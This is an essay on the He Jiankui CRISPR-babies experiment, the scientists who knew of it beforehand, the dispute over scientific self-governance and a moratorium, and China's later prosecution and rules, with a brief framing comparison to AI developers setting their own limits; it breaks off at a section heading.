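# The He Jiankui CRISPR-babies case: did scientific self-governance fail, and what does it teach about AI?

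## The scientists' rules, the experiment and the people who knew

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA his team had altered at the embryo stage. Nobody had reported such a birth before. An international summit of scientists had declared three years earlier that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way. Other scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sent He Jiankui (the family name is He) to prison.

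The case has become a test of scientific self-governance, in which scientists set and uphold limits on their own research with little or no legal compulsion. Some observers think the rules were sound and one man broke them. Others think the way scientists made and upheld the rules helped produce the experiment. The dispute also interests people who work on artificial intelligence, where developers write many of the limits on their own work. Self-governance involves setting rules, detecting breaches, stopping them before harm is done, and deterring repetition. A scientific community can be good at setting rules and hopeless at detecting breaches, so a single verdict on self-regulation tends to hide which tasks were done well and which were not.

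The experiment used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that researchers adapted from bacteria. A short strand of RNA, designed to match a chosen stretch of DNA, guides an enzyme called Cas9 to that stretch, and the enzyme cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the break, often leaving a small deletion or insertion that disables the gene. Two common problems in embryos are cuts at the wrong place (off-target edits) and edits that reach some cells but not others, which produce a patchwork known as a mosaic.

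The ethics of gene editing depend most on which cells are edited. Somatic editing changes body cells, such as blood or liver cells, and affects only the patient. Heritable genome editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm used to start a pregnancy, so the change can pass to descendants. Regulators already had rules for somatic gene therapy but far fewer for heritable editing.

### From Asilomar to the 2017 report

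Geneticists had written limits for themselves before. In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that *E. coli*, a gut bacterium and the usual laboratory host, might carry tumour genes into the people who handled it. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to halt this work until an international meeting had assessed the hazards, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

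That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under containment rules. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* is based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. It describes four levels, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to passing through air locks and showering on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory, and the participants deferred a few experiments, including the cloning of toxin genes.

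The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976. Legislators also proposed binding controls, but none became law. However, the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold the money, so the scheme that people remember as voluntary carried a penalty, at least in the United States. The process in which leading researchers pause their work, meet, define the risks and write the rules is now known as the Asilomar model.

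In 2015 Chinese researchers edited human embryos in a dish, with no intention of starting a pregnancy, and scientists followed the same model again. The US academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted a summit that December. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who had belonged to Berg's 1974 group, chaired the organising committee, and Berg was a member. The committee's statement, published as the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible until researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed application was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight. The committee wrote that no proposed use met these criteria and that an embryo edited in basic research should not be used to establish a pregnancy.

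The rule was fairly clear, but it left open how anyone would recognise a societal consensus and whose society counted. It also named no body to receive reports of a breach and set no penalty for one.

Fourteen months later, a committee of the US National Academies gave more detailed conditions in *Human Genome Editing* (2017). It concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted", but only after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. It set out ten criteria. There had to be no reasonable alternative, and the aim had to be preventing a serious disease. The edited gene had to be convincingly shown to cause that disease or strongly predispose to it, and the edit had to convert it into a version already common in the population and associated with ordinary health. The committee also asked for credible data on risks and benefits, follow-up across generations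 and as much transparency as patients' privacy allowed. Instead of societal consensus, the criteria required continued reassessment with broad public participation, which is a weaker demand. The committee conceded that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" were "necessarily vague" and expected different societies to interpret them differently.

National laws on heritable editing were patchy. Congress had barred the US Food and Drug Administration from reviewing proposals for it. China's 2003 ethical guidelines ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but Chen, Ma and colleagues point out in *Making sense of it all* (2021) that the guidelines were not legally binding.

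### The experiment

He Jiankui wanted to disable a gene called CCR5, which codes for a protein on immune cells that HIV uses to enter them. People who inherit two broken copies of the gene are highly resistant to infection. He planned to edit embryos from couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019), by the journalist Jon Cohen, gives the most detailed chronology.

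At a small meeting in California in January 2017, He Jiankui told leading CRISPR researchers that creating gene-edited humans before resolving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, on 7 March, he applied to HarMoniCare, a private hospital in Shenzhen, for ethics approval. The application compared the project to the Nobel-winning invention of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and, according to the trade magazine GEN, cited the National Academies' report in support. It carried seven signatures, but the hospital later stated that its committee had never met on the matter and that it suspected forgery. Provincial investigators concluded that the ethics papers were forged. Yet the committee's chairman, Lin Zhitong, had told Marilynn Marchione of the Associated Press for her November 2018 story on the births, "We think this is ethical." No published evidence resolves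 this discrepancy.

A Beijing AIDS charity helped find volunteers. On 10 June 2017 two couples came to SUSTech for a 50-minute consent meeting, which a member of the laboratory filmed. Both agreed to take part, and six more couples followed. The forms described the project as AIDS vaccine development. The trial's offer of free fertility treatment gave the couples an unusual reason to sign, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. Investigators found that the team had sent other people to take the blood tests in the volunteers' place.

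The medical case for the edit was weak. Drugs kept the fathers' HIV suppressed, and the team washed the sperm before fertilisation, a standard procedure that removes the virus from the sample. That step already protected the embryos from the father's infection. The edit could add only protection against catching HIV later in life, which people can prevent by ordinary means and treat if prevention fails. Editing also carried unknown risks, and people without a working CCR5 gene are known to be more vulnerable to West Nile virus and more likely to die of influenza.

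According to He Jiankui, his team edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 of them in six attempts before achieving the twin pregnancy. An email from early April 2018 announced the pregnancy and gave the date of the embryo transfer as ten days earlier. The mother gave birth in October.

It is doubtful that the edits achieved their stated aim of HIV resistance. The team reported that one twin had changes in both copies of the CCR5 gene and the other in only one, which would leave her open to infection. The researchers knew this before they transferred the embryos. The geneticist George Church, who defended the aim, told Marchione that using the second twin's embryo suggested the team's main interest was testing the technique. Cohen reported in *After last week’s shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies* that others who studied the data slides thought both girls had at least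 one normal copy. Neither girl carries the natural 32-letter deletion whose effects doctors have observed in living people. Their variants are new, and the team had not tested whether HIV could infect the girls' cells. He Jiankui said he had found no harmful off-target edits, while Chen and colleagues write that the procedure did cause changes elsewhere in the genome.

The experiment failed several clear criteria among the ten set in 2017. A reasonable alternative existed, and there was almost no transparency. A normal CCR5 gene does not cause disease, and the edits did not produce a version common in the population. Yet when the bioethicist Alta Charo, who had co-led the 2017 committee, raised the criteria with He Jiankui over dinner in Hong Kong, he said he had complied with every one.

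The experiment became public by accident. Ryan Ferrell, an American publicist working for He Jiankui, had planned a coordinated release a month or two after the second international summit on genome editing, which was due to open in Hong Kong on 27 November 2018. But on 8 November, He Jiankui entered the study in a Chinese clinical trial registry without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the entry, which included data from genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks, and published an article on 25 November. The article, which The Open Notebook's *Storygram* reprints with notes, did not establish that there had been a birth. The Associated Press reported one within hours, and He Jiankui posted videos defending the work.

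On 28 November he presented his data in Hong Kong to a packed hall and more than a million viewers online. He also disclosed that a second woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. A Chinese court confirmed the birth of that third child at the end of 2019.

### The circle of trust

He Jiankui kept the experiment secret from the public but not from all his colleagues. Ferrell compiled a list of about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was going on before November 2018, and called them the "circle of trust". They included scientists in China and the United States, business executives, a fertility doctor who discussed opening a clinic with He Jiankui, and at least one Chinese politician. Ferrell had an interest in showing that his client had not acted alone, but emails and interviews support a good part of the list.

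Michael Deem of Rice University in Houston, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, was closest to the work. Deem sat at the table during the June 2017 consent meeting and told Marchione that the volunteers "absolutely" understood the risks. He held a small stake in his former student's two companies. STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In ‘CRISPR Babies’ Project Than Previously Known* (2019) revealed that the manuscript sent to *Nature* named him as senior author. Three years later, according to an update to The Scientist's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, STAT cited an unnamed source who said Deem had regularly received trial data, including DNA sequences from the children's cells. Deem denies this through his lawyers, who also say that he did not meet the parents of the edited children.

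Stephen Quake, a Stanford bioengineer and He Jiankui's postdoctoral adviser, heard of the plan in August 2016. Quake says he called it a terrible idea and, when he saw that this wasn't working, urged ethics approval and proper consent instead. The emails he showed The New York Times for *Gene-Edited Babies* (2019) contain that advice but no instruction to stop. Quake replied to news of the pregnancy in April 2018, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

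Quake also told two other scientists, whom he has not named. He forwarded the April email to a senior gene-editing expert, who replied that he had assumed such a thing had already happened. In October he texted another prominent scientist about the birth, and that person did not seem surprised either. Their reactions are hard to reconcile with the shock the field expressed a few weeks later, and they suggest that some of its leading members had expected a breach sooner or later.

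Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, advised one of He Jiankui's companies, Direct Genomics, which had no part in the trial. In November 2017 the two men discussed using CRISPR to prevent HIV infection, a conversation that Mello describes as hypothetical. In April 2018 he too received an email about the pregnancy. *US Nobelist was told of gene-edited babies, emails show* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) quotes his reply, in which he objected that the experiment risked the child's health for no good reason and asked not to be "kept in the loop". He remained an adviser for eight more months and resigned on 6 December, after the scandal broke.

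Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had helped write the 2017 report, objected most bluntly. He Jiankui visited him in January 2018 and said an ethics panel had approved a trial. Porteus spent about 45 minutes explaining why the trial was wrong, watched his visitor's face redden, and assumed he had talked him out of it. "My regret is I didn't go public," Porteus told Cohen that December.

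William Hurlbut, a physician and bioethicist at Stanford, took a gentler approach in several long conversations with He Jiankui. Hurlbut knew that He Jiankui wanted to edit embryos for pregnancy and hoped that a friendship might slow him down. Their first meeting at Stanford was five days before the consent meeting in Shenzhen, which Hurlbut heard nothing about. He told The Stanford Daily that he had "no clue" that embryos had already been implanted. Hurlbut has since been the most open of the group about its shared role. "Many people knew, many people encouraged him," he told the Associated Press. His son Benjamin, a historian who became a leading critic of how scientists govern themselves, had also talked with He Jiankui about embryo editing before the news broke.

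Pei Duanqing, a stem-cell scientist in Guangzhou, signed the 2015 summit statement, served on the 2017 committee and helped to organise the Hong Kong summit. Two unnamed sources told Cohen that He Jiankui had told Pei about the implanted embryos a few months before that summit, and that Pei criticised him strongly. Pei declined to discuss it. If the sources are right, someone who had helped write the rule knew it had been broken, and the information still went no further.

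### Two university inquiries and a missing address

Rice opened an investigation of Deem as soon as the story broke. CBS News' *Rice University investigates scientist who worked with researcher on gene-editing babies* reported the university's statement that it had known nothing of the work and that the work, as described in the press, violated guidelines on scientific conduct. Fourteen months later, The Rice Thresher's *Rice Ph.D graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced* (2020) found no further public update. Deem left in the summer of 2020, and Rice has published no findings. There is therefore no official answer on whether Deem helped to run the trial, the most serious question about any American in the case.

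Stanford had a faculty member and an outside investigator review the conduct of Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut, after the president of SUSTech had written to accuse Quake of giving instructions for the experiment and its publicity, which Quake denied. Stanford University's *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* (2019) reports that the three had taken no part in the research and had no financial or organisational ties to it. It says they had voiced serious concerns to He Jiankui and, when he ignored them, had urged him to follow proper practice. He Jiankui had told them that he had ethics approval. The New York Times' *Stanford Clears Professor of Helping With Gene-Edited Babies Experiment* quotes a letter to Quake, which found that he had "observed proper scientific protocol". Stanford released none of the underlying evidence, and its statement does not address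 whether any of the three should have told someone, which was the question most people were asking. If Quake's conduct was proper protocol, protocol did not require a scientist to report a planned breach of the field's best-known rule.

Charo, who also helped to lead the Hong Kong summit, said afterwards that it was not clear how anyone would have raised a concern. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely reports in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019) that Porteus thought about telling somebody but did not know where to go. A worried scientist can approach a dean or an ombudsman within one university, but no such office existed for a scientist in California with doubts about one in Shenzhen. Quake spoke of the "mythical science police". After the births, the presidents of three national academies called for an international reporting mechanism, in effect admitting that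 none had existed.

People also kept quiet because scientists share unpublished work in confidence, so that rivals cannot scoop them, and because someone who reports a colleague risks losing collaborators and perhaps being sued for libel. Charo argued that scientists were not complicit if they advised a colleague to seek approval in the hope that an institution would step in. Quake similarly reasoned that a hospital committee had approved the study and would therefore manage it. But nobody in the circle appears to have checked with the hospital.

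Greely thinks the people who knew should have spoken up anyway. Chen and colleagues agree, citing professional codes under which scientists should report suspected misconduct even when doing so harms them. The lack of a formal channel is only a partial excuse, since any of the five dozen could have contacted SUSTech's president, China's health ministry or a journalist. Chen and colleagues also believe an early warning could have worked, because publicity, when it came, ended the trial immediately.

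The dates give that some support. Porteus heard of the plan in January 2018, about two months before the transfer that produced the twins. Mello and Quake learned of the twin pregnancy in April, too late to prevent it, but a report then might still have prevented the third child's, which was at an early stage in late November. We can't know whether officials in Shenzhen would have acted on a foreigner's phone call, because nobody made one. The breach came to light because He Jiankui had filed the paperwork himself.

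## Whether the fault lay with one scientist or with how science made its rules

Few scientists defended the experiment, and debate soon turned to who else deserved blame. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit answered in a closing statement, while three academic critics gave a very different answer in The Washington Post on 29 November 2018.

### The charge of misconduct

The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the procedure irresponsible. It listed an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed protocol, a failure to meet ethical standards for protecting research subjects, and a lack of transparency from planning to delivery. It said the work "failed to conform with international norms". On this view, the norms were adequate and He Jiankui broke them.

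The charges hold up well, and they rest mostly on rules about ethical review, consent and the balance of risk and benefit that are much older than CRISPR. Nobody claims that the genome-editing summits wrote those rules badly. Henry Greely goes furthest, saying in a panel discussion transcribed in *Semipublic Intellectual Sessions* (Webb, Kirksey and colleagues, 2021) that crossing into heritable editing mattered less than exposing people to high risks for very little benefit. Greely also noted that He Jiankui had government and business money he did not have to account for closely, so he never had to describe the experiment in a grant application. No funder had the control over him that the NIH had over American geneticists after Asilomar.

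The committee called the claim of a birth "unexpected". But one of its members, Porteus, had tried to talk He Jiankui out of the trial, and another, Pei, reportedly knew about the implanted embryos.

David Baltimore, who chaired the committee, went further than its statement when he declared "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community" minutes after He Jiankui's talk. Baltimore meant something narrower than the critics did. In the rest of the sentence, he blamed "a lack of transparency" (Hiltzik, 2018, in the Los Angeles Times). *Governing with public engagement* also quotes him as saying "we had no authority to stop him". Baltimore later wrote with the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, another committee member, that the 2015 statement contained important principles but "had failed to stop a rogue scientist" (Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, in *The Value and Limits of Statements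 from the Scientific Community*).

So Baltimore thought scientists had set sound rules and then failed to detect and stop a breach. Nothing in these remarks suggests he thought it was a mistake to leave the public out of the rule-making. But in an interview with Caltech, his university, he accepted that the decision on heritable editing would come down to what most people think is right.

The closing statement also contained the critics' best evidence. The committee judged the risks too great to permit trials, but said progress since 2015 suggested it was time to define a "translational pathway", meaning the technical and ethical conditions for moving heritable editing towards trials. These would include standards for laboratory evidence and editing accuracy, checks on practitioners' competence and enforceable rules of professional behaviour. The committee proposed an international forum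 for public dialogue but did not repeat the 2015 demand for broad societal consensus. Greely readily calls He Jiankui a rogue scientist, but he also wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the scientific leaders' silence on public acceptance was "a self-inflicted wound".

### The case against the rule-makers

Hurlbut, Jasanoff and Saha (2018) titled their Washington Post article *The Chinese gene-editing experiment was an outrage. The scientific community shares blame*. Benjamin Hurlbut is the historian who had talked with He Jiankui before the births, Sheila Jasanoff studies science and democracy at Harvard, and Krishanu Saha is a bioengineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They had already made this argument in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), which came out before the first summit and warned its organisers against copying Asilomar.

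Their first objection is that the Asilomar model narrows the debate to "the risks that scientists know best". The 1975 rules focused on laboratory containment. The organisers kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda, and nobody from the developing world attended. The participants also ignored the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess its risks. Farmers, ecologists and consumers later raised many of these matters in a long and bitter fight over genetically modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and "making it in private".

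In *Taking responsibility* (2025), written for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut argued that self-regulation may secure scientists' autonomy for a while but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". He was blunter in his slides for a 2019 policy meeting, where he wrote, "Self-governing science is rogue science" (Hurlbut, 2019). According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos, who led the planning of an anniversary summit, described three rival memories of Asilomar: a model of responsibility, an elitist exercise, and a needless disruption of good research.

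The crop dispute is decent evidence that a narrow agenda leads to public distrust later, but not that it makes scientists break rules. Geneticists complied with the 1974 pause, and the 2015 essay predicted public conflict, not a secret pregnancy.

The critics also argue that scientists changed the question from whether to make edited babies to how. The shift began with the 2017 criteria. Richard Hynes, who co-chaired the committee behind them, said in STAT's *Leading scientists call for global moratorium on creating 'CRISPR babies'* (2019) that "we specified what would be required to move forward". After the births, leaders of American and Chinese academies called for "broad scientific consensus" on standards for reproductive editing. A commentary from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, accused these leaders of claiming the decision for scientists who agreed with them.

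In 2019 the US academies and the Royal Society set up an international commission to define the pathway. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha called this "premature and problematic" in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019), because one commission would set the agenda for countries with very different regulatory cultures. They wanted scientists to examine their own practices alongside other scholars and public representatives from varied social, political and religious backgrounds. Scientific American's *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* is blunter, saying that setting up the commission "prejudges the issue" because a self-appointed group would work out conditions for something humanity had not agreed to do.

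*Gene Editing* (2021), an article in the Hastings Center Report, offers a good reply to this by arguing that questions about how to proceed come first, because nobody can judge whether clinical use is acceptable without some model of responsible use. That seems right, since a public debate about an undefined procedure wouldn't get far. But the people drafting the model also chose the timetable, and they were planning the route to trials when the wider debate had barely started.

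Finally, the critics blame a scientific culture that rewards whoever is first. *Decoding the CRISPR-baby stories* (2021) traces He Jiankui's plans to "stories about how science progresses and how heroes are made". It singles out a January 2017 meeting in Berkeley, California, hosted by Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing. A reviewer for American Scientist (2021) met He Jiankui there and thought he came away believing that scientists have a duty to defy convention when the results could benefit humanity. In *Genetically Modified Babies*, published in the magazine Vision, William Hurlbut said that He Jiankui wanted fame and an important "first" but also sincerely hoped to help people. In China, the state broadcaster had already profiled him as the inventor of a gene-sequencing machine. Chen and colleagues report that the *People's Daily Online* at first hailed the births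 as a historic breakthrough and then deleted the item.

This part of the argument has the best support, but much of it has little to do with summits. Eben Kirksey, an anthropologist who obtained documents from the laboratory and interviewed parents, told the 2021 panel that He Jiankui first meant to edit a gene linked to cholesterol. He switched to CCR5 after a Communist Party official took him to a village where many people had caught HIV. Between the births and the Hong Kong summit, he spent time in Hainan province discussing a 100-doctor clinic with an enthusiastic provincial government. The philosopher John Dupré concluded on the same panel that the real problem was "a rogue system" in which profit drives decisions. If so, inviting more of the public to the summits would have changed little, because much of the encouragement came from officials and business partners.

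### Did He Jiankui think he was complying?

Critics argue that the academies' documents contributed to the experiment because an ambitious scientist could read them and believe he was following them. Hurlbut told STAT that He Jiankui had weighed the criteria in the 2015 statement, the 2017 report and an earlier paper by leading scientists, and "believed he had checked all the boxes". Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, also point to his use of the 2017 report, and his assurance to Alta Charo is consistent with this. Nobody else was responsible for checking whether he had met the criteria, so he made that judgment himself.

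The dates weaken this theory. Quake heard of the plan in August 2016, six months before the National Academies published the report, so the report cannot have inspired the plan. He Jiankui also knew the norm, since he had stated it himself at the Berkeley meeting and Porteus had later repeated it to him in person.

The forged ethics papers and the substitute blood donors are hard to reconcile with the idea that He believed he was acting ethically. Some of the concealment has other explanations. According to Kirksey, the parents wanted secrecy because people in China can lose their jobs if their HIV status comes out. The substitute donors helped the team evade a Chinese rule on fertility treatment, not the academies' criteria. Someone can sincerely believe a project is ethical and still deceive the officials who stand in the way. But the 2017 criteria required strict oversight and transparency,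 and he provided neither.

He Jiankui most likely decided to do the experiment first and then found a report he could quote in its favour. The report's conditional wording made that easier. A flat prohibition would have removed that excuse, but it probably wouldn't have changed his plan.

### The dispute over a moratorium

Hurlbut is more confident that a prohibition could have prevented the experiment. He told STAT that if scientists had used the word "moratorium", meaning a categorical ban on reproductive uses, "it wouldn't have happened". Yet in the Washington Post article a few months earlier, he and his colleagues had described the 2015 summit's outcome as "a call for a voluntary international moratorium". If they understood the summit's statement that way even though it didn't use the word, He Jiankui could have too.

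In March 2019 Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019) asked for the word in *Nature*, in an article called *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. Eric Lander headed the Broad Institute, a genetics centre in Massachusetts, and Françoise Baylis is a Canadian philosopher. Their 16 co-signatories included Paul Berg and two CRISPR pioneers, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. Governments would pledge to allow no clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it

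- gave public notice, perhaps two years ahead, and discussed the plan internationally;
- found the use justified after an open technical and ethical evaluation;
- established that there was broad societal consensus at home, which national authorities would judge as they do on other contested questions.

Somatic editing and laboratory research on embryos could continue. The signatories thought a treaty would be too rigid and pointed to UNESCO's failed attempt at a binding convention against human cloning. They also asked clinics, institutions and individual researchers to pledge to report any unsanctioned attempt they learned of, which the circle of trust had not done.

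Francis Collins, the NIH director, backed the proposal and told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that this was the US government's position. Berg thought the existing language had been too soft, and he says in Science News Explores' *Some scientists ask for ban on the gene editing of babies* that "clucking" about irresponsible experiments wasn't enough.

The opponents agreed that it was too early to make edited babies, but they objected to a moratorium for different reasons. George Church called it "posturing" without enforcement, and compared enforcement to the radar guns that catch speeding drivers. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long it would last and who would lift it. Doudna worried that it would drive people into hiding, according to WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*. In Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium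 on Editing Inherited Genes*, she said she preferred international requirements with penalties such as loss of funding, laboratories and the right to publish. Baltimore disliked firm rules in such a fast-moving field and called a ban "draconian", according to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019).

Both camps opposed any clinical use for now, but they differed on who could lift that rule. Charo and Greely were right about the rule itself. Charo thought the camps were saying nearly the same thing ("There is no real daylight, only a dictionary"), and Greely saw the fight over the word as partly political theatre. But STAT observed that the informal halt could end once genome scientists agreed among themselves that the technique was ready. Lander and colleagues wrote that the decision must not belong to scientists, or even to the scientific and medical community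 as a whole, and so conceded a good part of what Hurlbut, Jasanoff and Saha had been arguing.

The proposal was weaker as a response to He Jiankui, even though the scandal had prompted it. Its leading author, Lander, admitted that a moratorium wouldn't stop rogue scientists, but he called the objection "irrelevant" because he cared about whether countries would permit heritable editing.

The academies' commission published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* in September 2020. It concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise edits reliably without unwanted changes. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no other chance of having an unaffected child related to them both. It also called for countries to hold wide public discussions before deciding whether to permit heritable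 editing, and for an international channel for reporting breaches. Critics had feared that the commission would make clinical use easier. The report did describe a way to proceed, but under conditions so narrow that the CCR5 experiment could never have met them.

In 2023 the committee of the third summit, which Lovell-Badge chaired, still called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", and Baltimore and Lovell-Badge quote its finding that the necessary governance was not in place. In May 2025 two professional societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry alliance went further and called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members work on somatic treatments and have good reason to worry that the public will confuse these with edited babies. One of Lander's co-signatories, Wei Wensheng of Peking University, raised the same worry in 2019.

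### What the books conclude

The main books on the case divide along similar lines. In *The Code Breaker* (2021), a biography of Doudna, Walter Isaacson treats He Jiankui as a rogue who broke scientific norms. Greely does the same in *CRISPR People* (2021), and an excerpt in Stanford Law School's magazine calls the experiment "grossly reckless, irresponsible, immoral, illegal". The *American Scientist* reviewer complains that both authors trust the scientists who developed CRISPR to write its rules. That seems unfair to Greely, who wanted national legislation and had written in 2019 that the decision belongs "ultimately to societies". The reviewer also asks what He Jiankui's crime was if he merely acted on an American ideal of disruptive innovation. One answer is that he deceived people, which the ideal did not require.

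Kevin Davies, who wrote *Editing Humanity* (2020), does not fit clearly on either side. On the 2021 panel he said the condemnation was deserved and stressed the extraordinary secrecy, but he found it just as extraordinary that prominent American scientists had known.

Baylis focuses more on who should decide than on who was guilty. In *An Elusive Consensus*, a review of Baylis's book *Altered Inheritance*, Cook-Deegan (2020) reports Baylis's view that broad societal consensus is achievable, but not through a technical debate that a scientific elite dominates. Jasanoff and Hurlbut, whose proposed global observatory for genome editing Cook-Deegan also mentions, take a similar position.

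Kirksey wrote *The Mutant Project* (2020) partly to oppose the portrayal of He Jiankui as a rogue scientist, and his research does complicate that portrayal. Greely thought the consent form was terrible, but Kirksey watched the recordings of the consent meetings and found the questioning serious, although the team played down how unprecedented the experiment was and implied that it had government support. Kirksey also uncovered some of the most damaging evidence against He Jiankui. The twins were born prematurely, had trouble breathing and spent their first weeks in intensive care. One of them was still there when He Jiankui released a video describing them as healthy, and he left the premature birth out of his Hong Kong talk and the paper he sent to *Nature*.

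## What China's punishment and later oversight show about deterrence

He Jiankui faced consequences quickly. Chinese scientists condemned him on the day he announced the births, his university dismissed him eight weeks later, and a court sent him to prison 13 months after the announcement. A defender of voluntary norms can argue that they worked, because the limits had been stated publicly, other scientists recognised the breach at once, and the punishment was severe enough to deter imitators. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since the third child's.

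But this argument doesn't distinguish between the reactions of his peers, his employer and the state. Only his peers' reaction can be credited entirely to scientific self-governance.

### Condemnation, dismissal and prison

The bioethicists Renzong Qiu, Ruipeng Lei and Xiaomei Zhai describe how other scientists reacted in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. On the day of the announcement, 122 Chinese scientists accused He Jiankui of violating scientific, ethical and legal norms, and hundreds more signed their statement within days. This self-governance was fast, but it came after journalists had exposed the work. Signing required little sacrifice, and the statement damaged only He Jiankui's reputation. The three bioethicists concluded that self-regulation is "necessary but not sufficient".

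SUSTech followed the government's lead when it fired He, although an employer that enforces professional standards is arguably part of self-governance too. The university announced the dismissal on 21 January 2019, after provincial investigators had reported their findings, according to Scientific American's *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University*.

Investigators in Guangdong found that He Jiankui had started the project in June 2016, raised the money himself, recruited a team that included people from overseas, and deliberately evaded supervision, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). They promised to hand suspected criminals to the police. On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two collaborators, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, of illegal medical practice. All three pleaded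 guilty. The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000), Zhang to two years, and Qin to a suspended term of 18 months, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The authorities also banned them for life from reproductive medicine, according to Chemistry World, and from applying for research funds, according to The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid*.

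A scientist considering repeating the experiment would fear prison more than an open letter, and scientific societies can't send anyone to prison. Norms may have helped officials see how serious the breach was, and prosecutors cited ethical principles alongside regulations. But China had banned implanting edited embryos in 2003, twelve years before the first summit.

### A licensing offence

The three were charged under Article 336 of China's Criminal Law, which punishes people who practise medicine without a licence. None of them was qualified as a doctor, and prosecutors apparently had no charge that applied more closely to editing embryos. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) point out in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the 2003 guidelines set no charge or sentence for a breach. Officials who enforced rules of this kind could often do no more than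 issue a warning or a notice of criticism. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, likewise finds no clear criminal liability before 2018.

Deterrence depends on what people expect before they act. Anyone who read the Chinese rules on embryos in 2017 would have expected a reprimand at worst, so He Jiankui's prison sentence doesn't show whether a known threat of prison would have stopped him. A licensed fertility doctor might have escaped the same charge. Chen Xingliang, a law professor at Peking University, told Xinhua that even qualified doctors must not violate laws and regulations, but the embryo rules carried no prison sentence.

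A punishment deters best when people know exactly what it was for, but the court did little to make that clear. Within days, Lei and Qiu (2020) complained in *Chinese Bioethicists* that the court had published no explanation and that the reported wording was ambiguous.

### The rules China wrote afterwards

Chinese legislators soon created an offence that covered conduct like He's. In May 2020 they added an article on research with human genes and embryos to the Civil Code. That December they amended the Criminal Law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo has faced up to seven years in prison, with or without a medical licence.

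In February 2023 four government bodies revised the rules on ethics review. The sociologist Joy Zhang and Ruipeng Lei, who had advised on the drafting, assess them in The Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?* The new rules cover studies of embryos, tissue and health data at every research institution, including those that work with companies. Researchers now face penalties if they fabricate a hospital's approval or use it for work done elsewhere, as He Jiankui did.

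Zhang and Lei also found gaps. The measures do not directly address privately funded research. Researchers must record their studies in a national database, but nobody has to review or approve the entries. He Jiankui had put his own study on record in China, and no authority examined it.

In guidelines issued in July 2024, a subcommittee of China's national ethics committee called any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed". Officials may consider it only when researchers have resolved the safety and effectiveness issues and there is "a broad social consensus". The guidelines are very close to the 2015 summit statement, which scientists wrote with no means of enforcing it. This similarity in official Chinese guidance is probably the best evidence that the summits achieved something.

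The rule is still vague, though. Li surveyed 1,080 people and found that awareness of the gene-edited babies ranged from 12% among the least educated to 44% among the most educated. A consensus would be hard to claim when most people have not heard of the best-known case. Zou and colleagues also see a more supportive attitude to innovation in the guidelines than in earlier policy.

The critics' other complaints are about enforcement. Zou and colleagues say that three agencies share responsibility for human genome editing and none of them leads. Li adds that evidence is difficult to collect in such a specialised field. Most of the reforms raised penalties or widened review, and few made a secret experiment easier to find.

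### A death that stayed secret for sixteen months

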